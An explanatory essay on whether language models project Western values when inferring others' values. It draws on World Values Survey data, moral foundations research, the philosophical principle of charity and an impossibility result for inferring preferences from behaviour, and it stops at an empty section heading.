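# Cultural skew in how language models read human values, and whether it is projection

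## Reading other people's values, and what projection means

Value inference means working out what a person or group values from their words, choices or circumstances. People do this every day. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it too, for example when a user asks why a relative behaved as he did or how people in another country would answer a survey. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) found that language models perform on psychological tasks most like people from Western, rich and democratic societies. The models may also read Western values into everyone else, but that is a separate claim and harder to test.

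Suppose an engineer turns down a promotion because the job is in another city and her ageing parents live ten minutes from her. Her manager, who has moved four times for work, concludes that she lacks ambition. A friend from university sees a free personal choice in which she weighed career against family and preferred family. An aunt who looked after her own parents sees a daughter doing her duty, and would find it odd to call that a preference. All three have the same facts. Each is an interpreter, meaning the person or system that does the inferring. A language model is also an interpreter if the manager asks it why she said no.

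Cultural psychologists have documented something close to each of these readings. In the five studies of *What Counts as a Choice?*, Americans were more likely than Indians to see their own and other people's actions as choices, whether the actions were mundane or important. *A Cultural Psychology of Agency* adds that Americans tend to treat morality between people as a matter of personal choice, while Indians tend to treat it as a duty that comes with one's role. The manager's reading resembles a more serious case from research on Hurricane Katrina, which Markus (2016) discusses in *What moves people to action?*. Survivors who left as the storm hit explained their actions by preference and personal control. Those who stayed lacked the resources to leave, and they talked about keeping strong, having faith and caring for others. Observers and first responders described those who stayed as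 unmotivated. Markus's general point is that when an interpreter's assumptions about what motivates action do not hold in the other person's setting, the interpreter will tend to find that person irrational, deficient or even immoral.

The refusal alone doesn't show that the aunt is right and the friend wrong. Doing what others expect often goes together with a sense of choice, as Markus argues, and the Indians in *A Cultural Psychology of Agency* associated high satisfaction both with acting autonomously and with meeting social expectations. The engineer may be doing her duty gladly. An interpreter who insists that she must be acting from either duty or choice is assuming that the two exclude each other.

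### Projection and stereotyping

Projection here means misreading others in a way that leans toward the interpreter's own values. The friend projects if she would stay near her own parents only if she felt like it, and assumes the same of the engineer, who in fact acted from duty. If she guessed right, she did not project, even if she gave the guess little thought. The manager's mistake is less obvious because he thinks the engineer has too little ambition, rather than assuming she shares his. But his values still affect his reading, because he takes for granted that a decision about a promotion must be about ambition, and so judges her by what matters to him.

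Stereotyping is a different error. The interpreter forms a simplified image of a group and infers the values of an individual, or of the whole group, from that image. A colleague who hears that the engineer's family is Chinese and concludes that she had no say in the matter is stereotyping. A stereotype may exaggerate how much a group differs from the interpreter, so it can bias a reading in the opposite direction from projection.

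People stereotype even their own compatriots in this way. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012), 2,212 Americans filled in a moral questionnaire, either with their own answers or as they thought a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. They correctly judged that liberals put more weight on compassion and fairness, and conservatives on loyalty, respect for authority and purity, but they exaggerated the differences. If they had simply projected their own answers onto the other camp, they would have underestimated the differences.

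### WEIRD samples, and two questionnaires

WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. Psychologists coined the label to criticize their own discipline. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) pointed out that psychologists routinely published claims about "people" based on very narrow samples. In an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, 68% of research subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. Two thirds of the American samples in the main journal of social psychology consisted solely of psychology undergraduates. The paper also reviewed the available comparisons between populations, on matters from visual illusions to fairness and moral reasoning, and concluded that WEIRD subjects were frequently outliers.

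People who borrow the acronym WEIRD tend to omit two of that paper's qualifications. First, Henrich and colleagues compared industrialized with small-scale societies, then Western with non-Western ones, then Americans with other Westerners, but they warned against reading these comparisons as a single continuum. Second, they left personal values out of their review because they were examining psychology that people had assumed to be universal, and researchers already expected values to vary between societies. Applying the label to a language model's values therefore stretches it somewhat, although the review did cover moral reasoning.

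To judge whether an interpreter has misread a society, we need a record of what its members value. The usual benchmark is the World Values Survey (WVS). According to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* overview, researchers have carried out successive waves since 1981, in over 120 countries that contain almost 90% of the world's population. An eighth wave began in January 2024. The seventh has 290 items on topics including religion, migration and ethics. One is a statement the engineer's aunt might have made: "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents". *Family policy from a global perspective* (2025) gives this wording and the response scale, which runs from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly). The table shows the answers in the seventh wave's national files for China (World Values Survey, 2023), Australia (World Values Survey, 2023)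 and the Netherlands (World Values Survey, 2024).

| Country | Agree or agree strongly | Neither | Disagree or disagree strongly | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 98.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.4 |
| Australia | 32.5% | 32.9% | 33.5% | 3.0 |
| Netherlands | 11.9% | 28.4% | 54.3% | 3.6 |

These are raw counts of respondents, not weighted to match each population, and the averages leave out people who gave no answer. They are a rough guide to national opinion, but a difference this large is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. Opinion also varies widely among rich Western democracies. Australian respondents split almost evenly on a duty that most Dutch respondents reject.

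Numbers like these make it easier to tell projection from stereotyping. Suppose an interpreter whose own answer is 4 guesses that the Chinese average is 2.5, when it is actually 1.4. The guess is off in the direction of the interpreter's own view, as it would be under projection. This is weak evidence, though, because a cautious guesser who shades every estimate toward the middle of the scale could make the same error. Japan provides a different case. *Family policy from a global perspective* puts it among the countries with the highest rates of disagreement on this item, near Germany and the United States, and suggests that the growth of public care for the elderly may be the reason. If the same interpreter reasons that Japan is a Confucian society where children naturally look after their parents, it will guess too low a number, erring away from its own answer of 4. This error is stereotyping,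 and correcting for projection would make it worse.

The other instrument that recurs in this research is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Moral foundations theory holds that cultures build their different moralities on a small set of shared intuitions. In the current version, the MFQ-2, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, distinguish six:

- care, i.e., concern about physical and emotional harm to others
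- equality of treatment and outcome
- proportionality, or reward according to contribution
- loyalty to one's group
- authority, which covers deference to legitimate authorities and the defence of tradition
- purity, the avoidance of bodily and spiritual contamination

Each foundation has six items. One of the authority items reads "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue", and respondents mark how well it describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). A person's score on a foundation is the average of their six answers. The engineer's decision could reflect a high score on authority, care, or both. Her decision alone doesn't show which, but the questionnaire measures the two separately.

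Atari and colleagues developed the MFQ-2 partly because the original questionnaire worked poorly across cultures. They used data from 25 populations, who answered in their local languages. The original had 30 items and five foundations, including a single foundation for fairness, which the MFQ-2 replaces with equality and proportionality. When other researchers tested a short form of the original in 27 countries, they found that people in different populations used the items differently, so equal scores from different countries did not mean the same thing. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) pairs the MFQ-2 with 19 WVS questions on ethical values and norms, whereas *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) uses the original MFQ, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

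### How a model comes to have answers

Developers build a language model in stages. They first collect a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, books and computer code, and train the model to predict it. The model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including arguments for and against filial duty, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. In the later stages, developers train it on human-written example answers and on judgements of which of two answers is better. Those judgements may come from people, or from another model that compares the answers with a written list of principles. Culture can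 enter at any of these points, through the people who wrote the text, judged the answers or drafted the principles. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work on the influence of the training text, noting that training on mostly English text can tilt a model toward WEIRD values and that the tilt may persist in multilingual settings.

### Expressing, attributing and acting on values

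"Western bias" in such a system can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse.

Cultural skew may concern the values a model expresses, meaning what the model itself says is right. Researchers usually measure these through the model's unprompted profile, the set of answers it gives when the prompt names no society or person. The questionnaires are an awkward fit for a language model because they ask how well a statement describes "you", and some statements, such as those about obeying one's parents, don't apply to it. *One Model, Many Morals* also found that the same models gave different moral profiles in different languages, and it does not treat the answers as direct evidence of a model's inner moral orientation. An unprompted profile is best taken as a regularity in what the model writes by default.

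The worry may instead concern the values a model attributes to others. Researchers ask the model how people in a named society would respond, and its answer is its country estimate. Graham and colleagues similarly asked their participants to answer as a typical liberal or conservative. Unlike the unprompted profile, a country estimate can be straightforwardly wrong, because it can be checked against a survey.

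Finally, surveys cannot settle whose values a model should act on. Suppose the engineer's brother asks a chatbot to help him persuade her to take the job. The model might follow his wishes, her wishes, the customs of their society or its developer's rules. Even if it could predict exactly what share of Chinese respondents accept a duty to care for parents, that would not determine what it should tell one Chinese engineer, who may be among the few who disagree.

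Most of the public evidence of skew concerns the values a model expresses, and does not by itself prove any error in the values it attributes to other people. An atheist historian can describe medieval piety accurately. Likewise, a model could answer 4 on the parental care item when no country is named and 1.4 when asked about China, without inconsistency. Its training text contains a great deal about what people in other societies believe, some of it written by those people, and learning this would help it predict text. But if the text has little on a society, the model may fall back on its default answers, which would be projection. It may also reproduce outsiders' image of a society if they wrote most of the text about it, which would be stereotyping. Only comparing the model's country estimates with survey data can show which of these happens, and how often.

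There is also an argument, older than language models, that the error comes from how interpretation works rather than from an accident of the training data. Some philosophers hold that we can understand another person only by assuming that she is mostly right and reasonable by our own standards, which they call the principle of charity. A language model's standards would have to come from its training, so if it understands others by looking for agreement with what it already holds, it may inherit the morality of the culture it learned from.

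## The principle of charity applied to values, and the charge of ethnocentrism

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language and mind, gave the best-known defence of the principle of charity, but the name is older. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, traces it to Neil Wilson, who proposed in 1959 that we take a name to refer to whichever individual makes the largest number of a speaker's statements true. Davidson distinguishes the principle from the advice to look for generous motives in other people, which we can follow or ignore only once we have largely understood them.

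### From meaning and belief to values

Suppose an interpreter meets a speaker whose language nobody has translated. At the start, she can observe only which sentences he accepts and in what circumstances. She could work out from this what his sentences mean if she knew what he believed, or what he believes if she knew what his sentences meant, but she knows neither.

Davidson's solution is to hold belief constant. The interpreter assumes that in plain cases the speaker is right about what is in front of him. If he accepts a sentence when it is raining nearby and not otherwise, she takes it to mean that it is raining. Davidson (2004) describes in *Problems of Rationality* how she would then test this guess. The speaker should be less confident of the sentence when he can hardly see the rain. If another of his sentences seems to mean that there is a patter on the roof, accepting it should make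 him more confident of the first. She may drop the guess later if it fits badly with everything else.

The interpreter could not start by assuming that the speaker might be wrong about the weather every time he spoke. His sentence could then equally mean that it is snowing or that the harvest is in, and nothing he did would be evidence against either reading.

A mistaken belief also needs a background of agreement to be about anything. Davidson imagines someone who believes that "pollux" is a disease and "castor" its cure. He may be wrong about the cure, but if he had no true beliefs about what a disease is, we would have no reason to suppose that he was thinking about disease. Two people who shared no beliefs would have no common subject to disagree about.

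In "Expressing Evaluations", an essay of 1984, Davidson adds desire as another unknown. He borrows from decision theory, the mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. A climber wants to see into the next valley. One mountain is an easy climb but may not have the view, while the other is a hard climb and certainly has it. Let S be the value she puts on climbing the easy mountain and seeing the valley, F the value of climbing it and seeing nothing, and H the value of the hard climb with its assured view. If p is the probability she gives to a view from the easy mountain, she will choose that mountain when

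p × S + (1 − p) × F > H, which means when p > (H − F) / (S − F).

In Davidson's version the three values are evenly spaced, say F = 0, H = 0.5 and S = 1. An interpreter who knows this and sees her set off up the easy mountain can infer that she thinks a view is more likely than not. Suppose instead that the interpreter loves hard climbs and assumes that she does too, so he puts H at 0.9. He will conclude from the same choice that she is more than 90% sure of getting a view, so projecting his values onto her also leads him to misread her beliefs.

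Davidson's own interpreter starts with even less. She knows only which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true, not what either means. Davidson sketches how she could use a pattern of such preferences to identify the speaker's expression for "not both", which can be used to define "and", "or" and "not". She would then work out the speaker's degrees of belief and strengths of desire, and after that the meanings of individual words.

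For this to work, the interpreter has to make the same assumption about values as about beliefs. People's desires, like their beliefs, have causes in the world around them. Davidson argues that the interpreter can work out what someone wants only by finding things they both respond to and treating their responses as basically similar. She must, in his words, "match up your values with mine; not, of course, in all matters", but enough for the remaining differences to make sense. The aunt who thinks the engineer did her duty and the friend who thinks she made a free choice can argue about it because they agree on a great deal, including that old people need looking after and that loneliness is bad.

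In "The Objectivity of Values" (1995), Davidson goes further and expects people's "enlightened" values to converge. These are the values they would have if they had all the non-evaluative facts right and fully understood one another. If two people seem to differ over what is just, and neither ignorance nor confusion explains it, he concludes that the difference is only apparent and results from bad interpretation. He reasons that a real dispute needs shared criteria for the disputed word, and that shared criteria settle who is right. He accepts that the right thing to do varies with time, place and custom, so an act can be objectively right in one setting and a similar act objectively wrong in another.

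### Lewis's version

David Lewis, another American philosopher, supposes in *Radical Interpretation* (1974) that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles. He asks how those facts fix what Karl believes, desires and means, and proposes six constraints. One is a principle of charity, which says we should interpret Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. Another, the Rationalization Principle, is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.

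Lewis anticipates the obvious protest about charity: "But that's only our opinion!" He answers with a question: "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" But he also thinks it crude simply to give Karl our own beliefs and desires wherever the other constraints allow. Karl has lived a different life, and we should credit him with the errors we would have made in his place. Lewis's improved version requires a single method of reasoning, call it R, and a single set of basic values, V, that fit both parties:

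- R applied to our evidence gives roughly our beliefs, and applied to Karl's evidence gives roughly Karl's beliefs.
- V applied to our beliefs gives roughly our desires, and applied to Karl's beliefs gives roughly Karl's desires.

Karl's desires can therefore differ greatly from ours, as long as the difference comes from his beliefs. The principle includes the word "roughly" because training can also change a person's basic values. Karl may have learned to like raw eel, for example. Lewis admits that we cannot tell from common sense exactly what training does, so he leaves its effects out of the principle and warns against applying the principle too strictly. Growing up in a culture is a kind of training, so the simplified principle leaves out the influence that matters most when an interpreter and a speaker come from different cultures.

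Lewis also disagrees with Davidson about where to begin. He doubts a method that relies so heavily on language, and prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from his life history and his behaviour as a whole before interpreting his words. Karl's behaviour can then more easily override the presumption that he is like the interpreter. If Karl keeps going out of his way to eat raw eel, the interpreter has good reason to think he likes it, even if the interpreter does not.

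### The charge of ethnocentrism

Ethnocentrism means treating the standards of one's own people as the measure of everyone else. The case against charity runs as follows:

1. An interpreter can understand people only by taking them to be mostly right, in what they value as well as in what they believe.
2. By "right" the interpreter can only mean right by the interpreter's own lights.
3. So the interpreter must take other people to share most of the interpreter's values.
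4. The interpreter learned many of those values from a particular culture, and people elsewhere do not all hold them.
5. So the interpreter will read that culture's morality into people who do not hold it.

Piper's *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* raises a version of this complaint, objecting that Lewis's principle of charity turns the evidence about Karl into an account of our own behaviour.

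Davidson accepts the first three steps. In an early essay he wrote that we should look for a theory on which the other person is "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", judged by our own standards. The fourth step is hard to deny when 98% of Chinese respondents and 12% of Dutch ones accept a duty to care for ageing parents. But the conclusion does not yet follow, because sharing most values with someone does not determine which ones are shared. A Dutch interpreter and a Chinese respondent may both want their children to live, dislike being lied to and prefer health to sickness, and still differ about what adult children owe their parents. The critic needs a further premise, that the interpreter looks for agreement wherever she can find it, on the disputed questions as well as the easy ones.

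Defenders of charity reject that premise. They think the interpreter should optimize agreement by finding the best overall fit, which can differ from the interpretation that yields the most agreement. Davidson points out that many considerations bear on each sentence and that they often conflict. The interpreter may have to accept a poor fit in one place to fit the rest of what someone says and does. Suppose the engineer's aunt gave up a career to nurse her father, criticizes neighbours who did not do the same, and brought up her children to expect it of themselves. If an interpreter who finds such duties oppressive insisted that she agrees with him deep down, he could not explain most of her life. Applying charity to all the evidence therefore counts against projecting his values onto her.

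This reply works only when the interpreter has plenty of evidence. If he has only a single remark, he has little to outweigh the presumption that the aunt is like him. Davidson also holds that disagreement over general principles is usually harder to make sense of than disagreement over particular acts. That seems right for principles of logic, but for moral principles it encourages the interpreter to assume that everyone shares his principles and to attribute every difference to circumstances, even when the principles differ.

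Another reply is that charity leaves room for errors we can explain. Davidson's example is someone who does not know that dogs bark, and so fails to realize on a dark night that there is a dog in front of him. We don't have to credit that person with our belief. This reply is less comfortable when applied to values. If a Dutch interpreter decides that Chinese respondents are making an understandable mistake about what children owe their parents, she has not projected, because she attributes to them exactly the view they hold. But she can still be ethnocentric, because she judges that view by her own standard. Davidson would add that the mistake could be the interpreter's, and he denies that agreement makes a shared value true.

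Davidson's most direct answer is that we can't complain that interpreters distort other people's thoughts by fitting them to their own unless we have some other conception of what those thoughts are really like, and he thinks we have none. The best interpretation available "is as objectively correct as can be", even though it reads the interpreter's standards into the other mind. This may answer someone who thinks that all understanding is distortion, but it doesn't defend the manager who decided that the engineer lacked ambition. His interpretation was far from the best available, since he could have asked her.

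### The principle of humanity

Richard Grandy proposed a different rule in "Reference, Meaning and Belief" (1973). According to Wikipedia's article *Principle of humanity*, the interpreter should assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and in some way to the real world, and should attribute the attitudes "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". Under this rule, the interpreter tries to make the speaker intelligible, and agreement matters only as far as it helps with that.

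The principles of charity and humanity lead to different interpretations when a mistake is natural. Suppose someone who has never heard of refraction sees a straight stick half under water and calls it bent. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity, and so tries to make him right, might decide that his word means "looks bent". An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity will conclude that he thinks the stick is bent and is wrong, as she would be in his position.

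The principle of humanity is often better than the principle of charity for interpreting values. For example, a Dutch interpreter who rejects the duty to care for one's parents might have to guess how people would answer in a country without pensions or nursing homes. If she assumed they shared her view, she would guess that they reject the duty too. Following the principle of humanity, she instead imagines having frail parents whom nobody else will look after, realizes that she would feel bound to care for them, and guesses that most people there accept the duty. The same reasoning could help her in Japan, where the growth of public care may be why so many people disagree with the survey statement.

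But she has imagined only different facts, and she is still moved by her own concern that her parents should not suffer. Suppose people in that country believe that children owe their parents care in return for their upbringing, even if the parents are rich and have private nurses. Then she has guessed the survey answer correctly but misunderstood their reasons. If the country built nursing homes and people still believed in the duty, her guess about the answer would be wrong too.

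She could try to include upbringing among the circumstances, and ask what she would want if she had grown up there, with their parents, teachers and stories. But her own values no longer help her answer. She needs to know what growing up there does to people, and she can learn that only from evidence about them. Davidson insists that his own method does not involve imagining oneself in someone else's shoes. He finds the question "what would I prefer if I were you?" unintelligible, and says it seems to have two answers: what I now prefer, and what you now prefer.

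The charge of ethnocentrism therefore still applies to the principle of humanity, though more narrowly. The interpreter now assumes that others want what she would want in their place, rather than what she actually wants, so how much she still projects depends on how much of their place she imagines. If she imagines only different material conditions, she still projects her basic values. Lewis's improved charity, which appeals to what we would have desired in Karl's place, has the same limitation, as he partly concedes in his remark about training.

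### Making people right by changing the subject

So far the danger has been that an interpreter gives other people her own values. She can also go wrong by deciding that they are not talking about the same thing. Dogramaci helps to explain how, by separating two rules that philosophers have both called charity. "Truth-Max" assigns people the beliefs that make them right as often as possible, within certain constraints. "Rationality-Max" assigns the beliefs that make their thinking and acting as rational as possible, and descends from Lewis. (An interpreter can overdo this too, and some language models credit people with more rationality than they have.)

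Dogramaci defends the view that there are plain moral truths and that we mostly know them. One objection is that communities with incompatible moral views cannot all be right, so any one of them, including ours, has probably had the bad luck to be wrong. He replies that the views may not be incompatible. An Aztec might call it permissible to cut out the heart of a human sacrifice, while an ancient Egyptian denies that it is. By Truth-Max, we should look for meanings that make both right. Dogramaci suggests that their words for "permissible" express different concepts, each true of the things that community applies it to. If so, they don't contradict each other or us. Davidson similarly allows that if speakers deviate wildly from our usage, we may decide that they do not mean what we mean.

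Rationality-Max has less clear implications. The philosopher Robert Williams argues that it usually preserves disagreement, and illustrates this with two invented characters. Sally and Suzy both call an act "W" if it fails to produce the most pleasure, and both blame people for W acts. Sally reached this view by considering many cases and arguing them through with people she trusts. Williams assumes for the sake of illustration that her theory is false, but she holds it rationally, so W can mean "wrong" when she uses it, and she can be mistaken about what is wrong. Suzy infers "this is W" directly from "this did not produce the most pleasure". If W meant "wrong", that inference would be irrational, so there is no definite answer to whether she means "wrong" by it.

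Dogramaci replies that people in real moral disputes resemble Suzy far more than Sally. Someone who eats a pork chop or condemns gay sex rarely reasons from a theory. He admits that this is an empirical question, and he relies on common sense to answer it. Someone who thinks that ordinary people do reason their way to moral views, even if only when challenged, can side with Williams. Dogramaci also doubts that holding a false moral theory rationally is as easy as Williams supposes.

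The choice matters when interpreting the engineer's aunt, who says that it is wrong to leave one's parents when they are old. Suppose she means just that. One interpreter, who cares mainly about welfare, takes her to mean that old people suffer when they are left alone, and assumes that a good nurse would satisfy her. He has projected his own values onto her. Another interpreter takes "wrong" to mean "not done in our family". This makes her remark true, so he can agree with it, but only because he has turned a moral claim into a report about custom. He has not projected his values, but he has made her seem more foreign than she is, and she would be right to feel that he was no longer addressing her moral claim.

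The second mistake is not harmless either. Davidson, drawing on the travel writer Bruce Chatwin, recalls that Darwin took the people of Patagonia for simple brutes with a language of grunts. A missionary, Thomas Bridges, later found that the language had a complex construction and a large vocabulary. Chatwin adds that many people found few words for moral ideas in such languages and assumed that the speakers had no such ideas. Those observers were ethnocentric, but they were hardly reading their own morality into the speakers.

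Survey answers expose projection better than they expose this other error. Both interpreters of the aunt might correctly predict that she would agree with the statement about parental care. To identify the interpreter who changed the subject, we would have to ask her whether a family with a different custom could be in the wrong.

### Doubts about objective values

Davidson's claim that enlightened values converge could greatly weaken the charge of ethnocentrism. If everyone we can understand shares a core of correct values with us, then we don't distort their values by attributing that core to them. Two critics doubt that his argument supports a conclusion this strong.

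Engel (2017), in *Davidson on the Objectivity of Values and Reasons*, thinks Davidson's argument is weaker for desires than for beliefs. If someone believes that a cloud is passing over the sun, we can infer that she also believes opaque things can block light, but if she wants an ice cream, we cannot infer that she wants a strawberry one. Desires constrain one another less than beliefs do, so sharing many desires with someone is weaker evidence that we share others. Engel concludes that only desires involving a judgement about what is good could support convergence. But Davidson's appeal to shared criteria then looks circular, because the criteria for a word such as "justice" are also evaluative and open to dispute. Engel also argues that even if Davidson's argument succeeded, it would not establish full moral realism, because Davidson ties reasons to what people would believe and desire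 under ideal conditions.

Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, accepts Davidson's theory of mind for the sake of argument and asks how much agreement it requires. He finds good support for convergence only on fairly basic values, above all consistency and coherence, without which we could not make sense of someone as an agent. Communists, liberals and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice, and this does little to settle what divides them. People may share a concept and still have no determinate answer to a question about it:

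- Applying the criteria may call for a further value judgement. Whether it is right to pay a man a compliment may depend on whether it will do him good.
- A new kind of case may allow more than one reasonable extension of the concept.
- Competent speakers may disagree about the criteria themselves.

Lillehammer adds that it doesn't help to say the two sides have different concepts, because they may still have to decide which concept to act on. Dogramaci's proposal faces the same difficulty, because even if the Aztec and the Egyptian are both speaking truly, they would still have to decide what happens to the prisoner if they shared a temple.

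Davidson writes that fairness, justice and social welfare have no special role in working out what people want. Lillehammer reads this as a sign that Davidson did not expect interpretation to guarantee agreement about them. The lack of such a guarantee weakens the charge of ethnocentrism as much as it weakens Davidson's case for objective values. If understanding the aunt requires agreement only on basic matters, an interpreter need not attribute his own view of filial duty to her. The third step of the charge is true only if "most of the interpreter's values" means mostly values that hardly anybody disputes.

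### A condition of having a mind, or a way of reading one

Much of the quarrel over charity comes from treating it as advice. Davidson encourages this by calling it a policy, but he then says that it is the only policy available and that it might be better seen as expressing a fact about creatures with thoughts. Lewis is more explicit that he is asking what makes it true that Karl has certain beliefs and desires, not how anyone could find out. The all-knowing interpreter in his story only dramatizes that question. Lewis (1983) later writes in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that the best scheme of interpretation for Karl's kind is "ipso facto correct". On this view, to desire fame is simply to be in a state that the scheme counts as desiring fame. Dogramaci likewise describes the pressure toward true beliefs as a feature of how minds come to represent anything, regardless of what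 onlookers think.

If charity is a condition of having beliefs and values at all, it cannot bias an interpreter, because the best overall interpretation is then correct by definition and there is nothing to distort. For the same reason, charity gives almost no guidance in a particular case. Even if everyone with values must share some of ours, we cannot infer whether the engineer shares this one.

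As a working method, charity means starting from the assumption that other people agree with us and revising it as evidence comes in. This method can fail, and treating charity as a condition of interpretation does not justify it. Suppose a society shares 90 of an interpreter's 100 values. If he assumes it shares all of them, he will be right about 90%. But researchers seldom write survey questions about matters on which everybody agrees. If a questionnaire covers only the ten values on which he and the society differ, he will get every answer wrong by making the same assumption.

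The harm done by the starting assumption depends on how much evidence follows it. Lewis's all-knowing interpreter has Karl's whole history to work from. The manager had only one refused promotion, and a language model may have only a few sentences from a user or the name of a country. With so little evidence, an interpreter has to start from some assumption about what people value. It could assume that they share its own values, but that is a poor starting point for people who grew up with different ones.

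## Why inferring values needs prior assumptions, and how they can carry a culture

An interpreter needs some starting assumption to infer what people value, however much of their behaviour it observes. In inverse reinforcement learning, an artificial intelligence technique, a program infers a reward function from what a person does. The function scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it. The usual versions of this technique assume that people act to get high scores, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that if the program does not know how rational the person is, no amount of behaviour can rule out any reward function.

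### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

Their argument splits a person into two parts. One is the reward function, R. The other is a planner, p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. Together they produce a policy, π, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation:

p(R) = π

The program can observe only the policy π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R, which is like recovering two numbers from their sum. For any reward function, some planner ignores it and produces π anyway, so every reward function fits. Observing for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the program has the whole policy.

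The engineer who turned down the promotion may have acted sensibly because she wants to live near her parents, or she may have lost her nerve even though she wants the career above everything. If we can assume any pattern of mistakes, both explanations can also fit everything else she ever does. A wrong guess could be very harmful. Whatever a program did to help her would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

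Most people would call the second account contrived and prefer the simpler one, a preference that philosophers call Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By that measure, three absurd accounts of the engineer are among the simplest:

- She wants nothing, and just behaves as she does.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and does it.
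- At every moment she wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always picks the option she likes least.

Any account that predicts her behaviour has to contain a description of it. These three accounts add almost nothing to that description, whereas a believable account has to add a great deal. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and a full account would have to specify how strongly, for whom, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this part of the argument but do not prove it. Their results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which a favoured account is very short.

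A more troubling problem is that a preference for simplicity cannot tell a person's values from their exact opposite. Suppose we have a believable account of the engineer's values and mistakes. If we reverse all her values, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever she wants, the two reversals cancel and the new account predicts the same behaviour. In symbols, if a planner p turns values R into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π, then (−p)(−R) = π. The two minus signs add very little to the length of a program, so the new account is almost as simple as the original.

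The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that this mattered in practice. He thought it ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, was trying to lose when he won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agrees, but he has played chess against his young daughter, tried to lose without making it obvious, and failed because she missed the trick he had left for her. Kasparov might do the same at home. The idea is absurd in the Deep Blue match because Kasparov was a champion playing in public for $700,000. An observer could not learn that from his moves alone, or learn that people care more about $700,000 than about the same sum in Monopoly money.

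Looking inside a person's head might help us infer what they value, but we would still have to interpret what we found. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a strong hand, whose opponent Bob has been playing very confidently. She stays in. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. If we could read her reasoning as computer code, we could see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but we would first have to interpret what the symbols in the code stood for.

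### The assumptions people share

People constantly infer one another's goals, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, about which goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. Examples are the principle of charity and Lewis's requirement that the beliefs and desires of the person being interpreted should give that person good reasons for what they do.

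We hardly notice such assumptions in ordinary cases. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that we can be confident even about the values of strangers. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is sure that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin presumably values his health. That inference would work almost anywhere. Guessing whether the cousin would turn down a promotion to stay near his parents would be much riskier, because the assumptions behind that guess differ from place to place.

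Judgements about what is rational differ too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Miller attributed this to their different conceptions of a person, rather than to differences in knowledge or experience. People within one culture also disagree. In experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about which choice in a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that any account of someone's goals and mistakes also contains information about the person who gave it, including their cultural background.

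### Language models as a source of assumptions

Armstrong later proposed that language models could supply the assumptions that behaviour cannot. People often write about what others want and where they go wrong, so a model that learns to predict human writing will absorb the assumptions behind those remarks. He tried this on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. In one prompt, Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for $700,000 and moved his queen to a worse square when a better one was available. Armstrong asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win, and GPT-3's output was that he definitely did. When the prompt had Kasparov make the same move against his young daughter, the output was that he probably cared more about her enjoying chess than about winning.

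This test was easy because the second prompt stated that Kasparov was trying to encourage his daughter to play. A more basic objection is that writing is also human behavior, so the impossibility result applies to it too, in the sense that nothing in the text proves its writers right about anyone's goals. Someone who uses a language model to infer values is still relying on assumptions, in this case the writers'.

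Two models can therefore interpret the same behaviour differently, depending on who wrote the text they learned from. Suppose most of what a model has learned about refusing promotions comes from English-language career advice, which treats a refusal as a failure of confidence. If the manager asks about the engineer, the model will tend to look for what held her back. A model that had learned mainly from novels in which grown children look after their parents might treat her decision as ordinary, and try to explain instead why the manager had moved four times.

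Real models learn from both kinds of text, and a mention of the engineer's family or country may be enough for a model to apply suitable assumptions. Without such a cue, it may apply whichever assumptions are most common in its training text. Later training can also affect which assumptions it applies. A reader who repeated Armstrong's prompts got the same results from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, but a huge range of unhelpful answers from the original version. The people who gave the feedback probably helped determine which assumptions the model used.

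### Weighing evidence against a starting point

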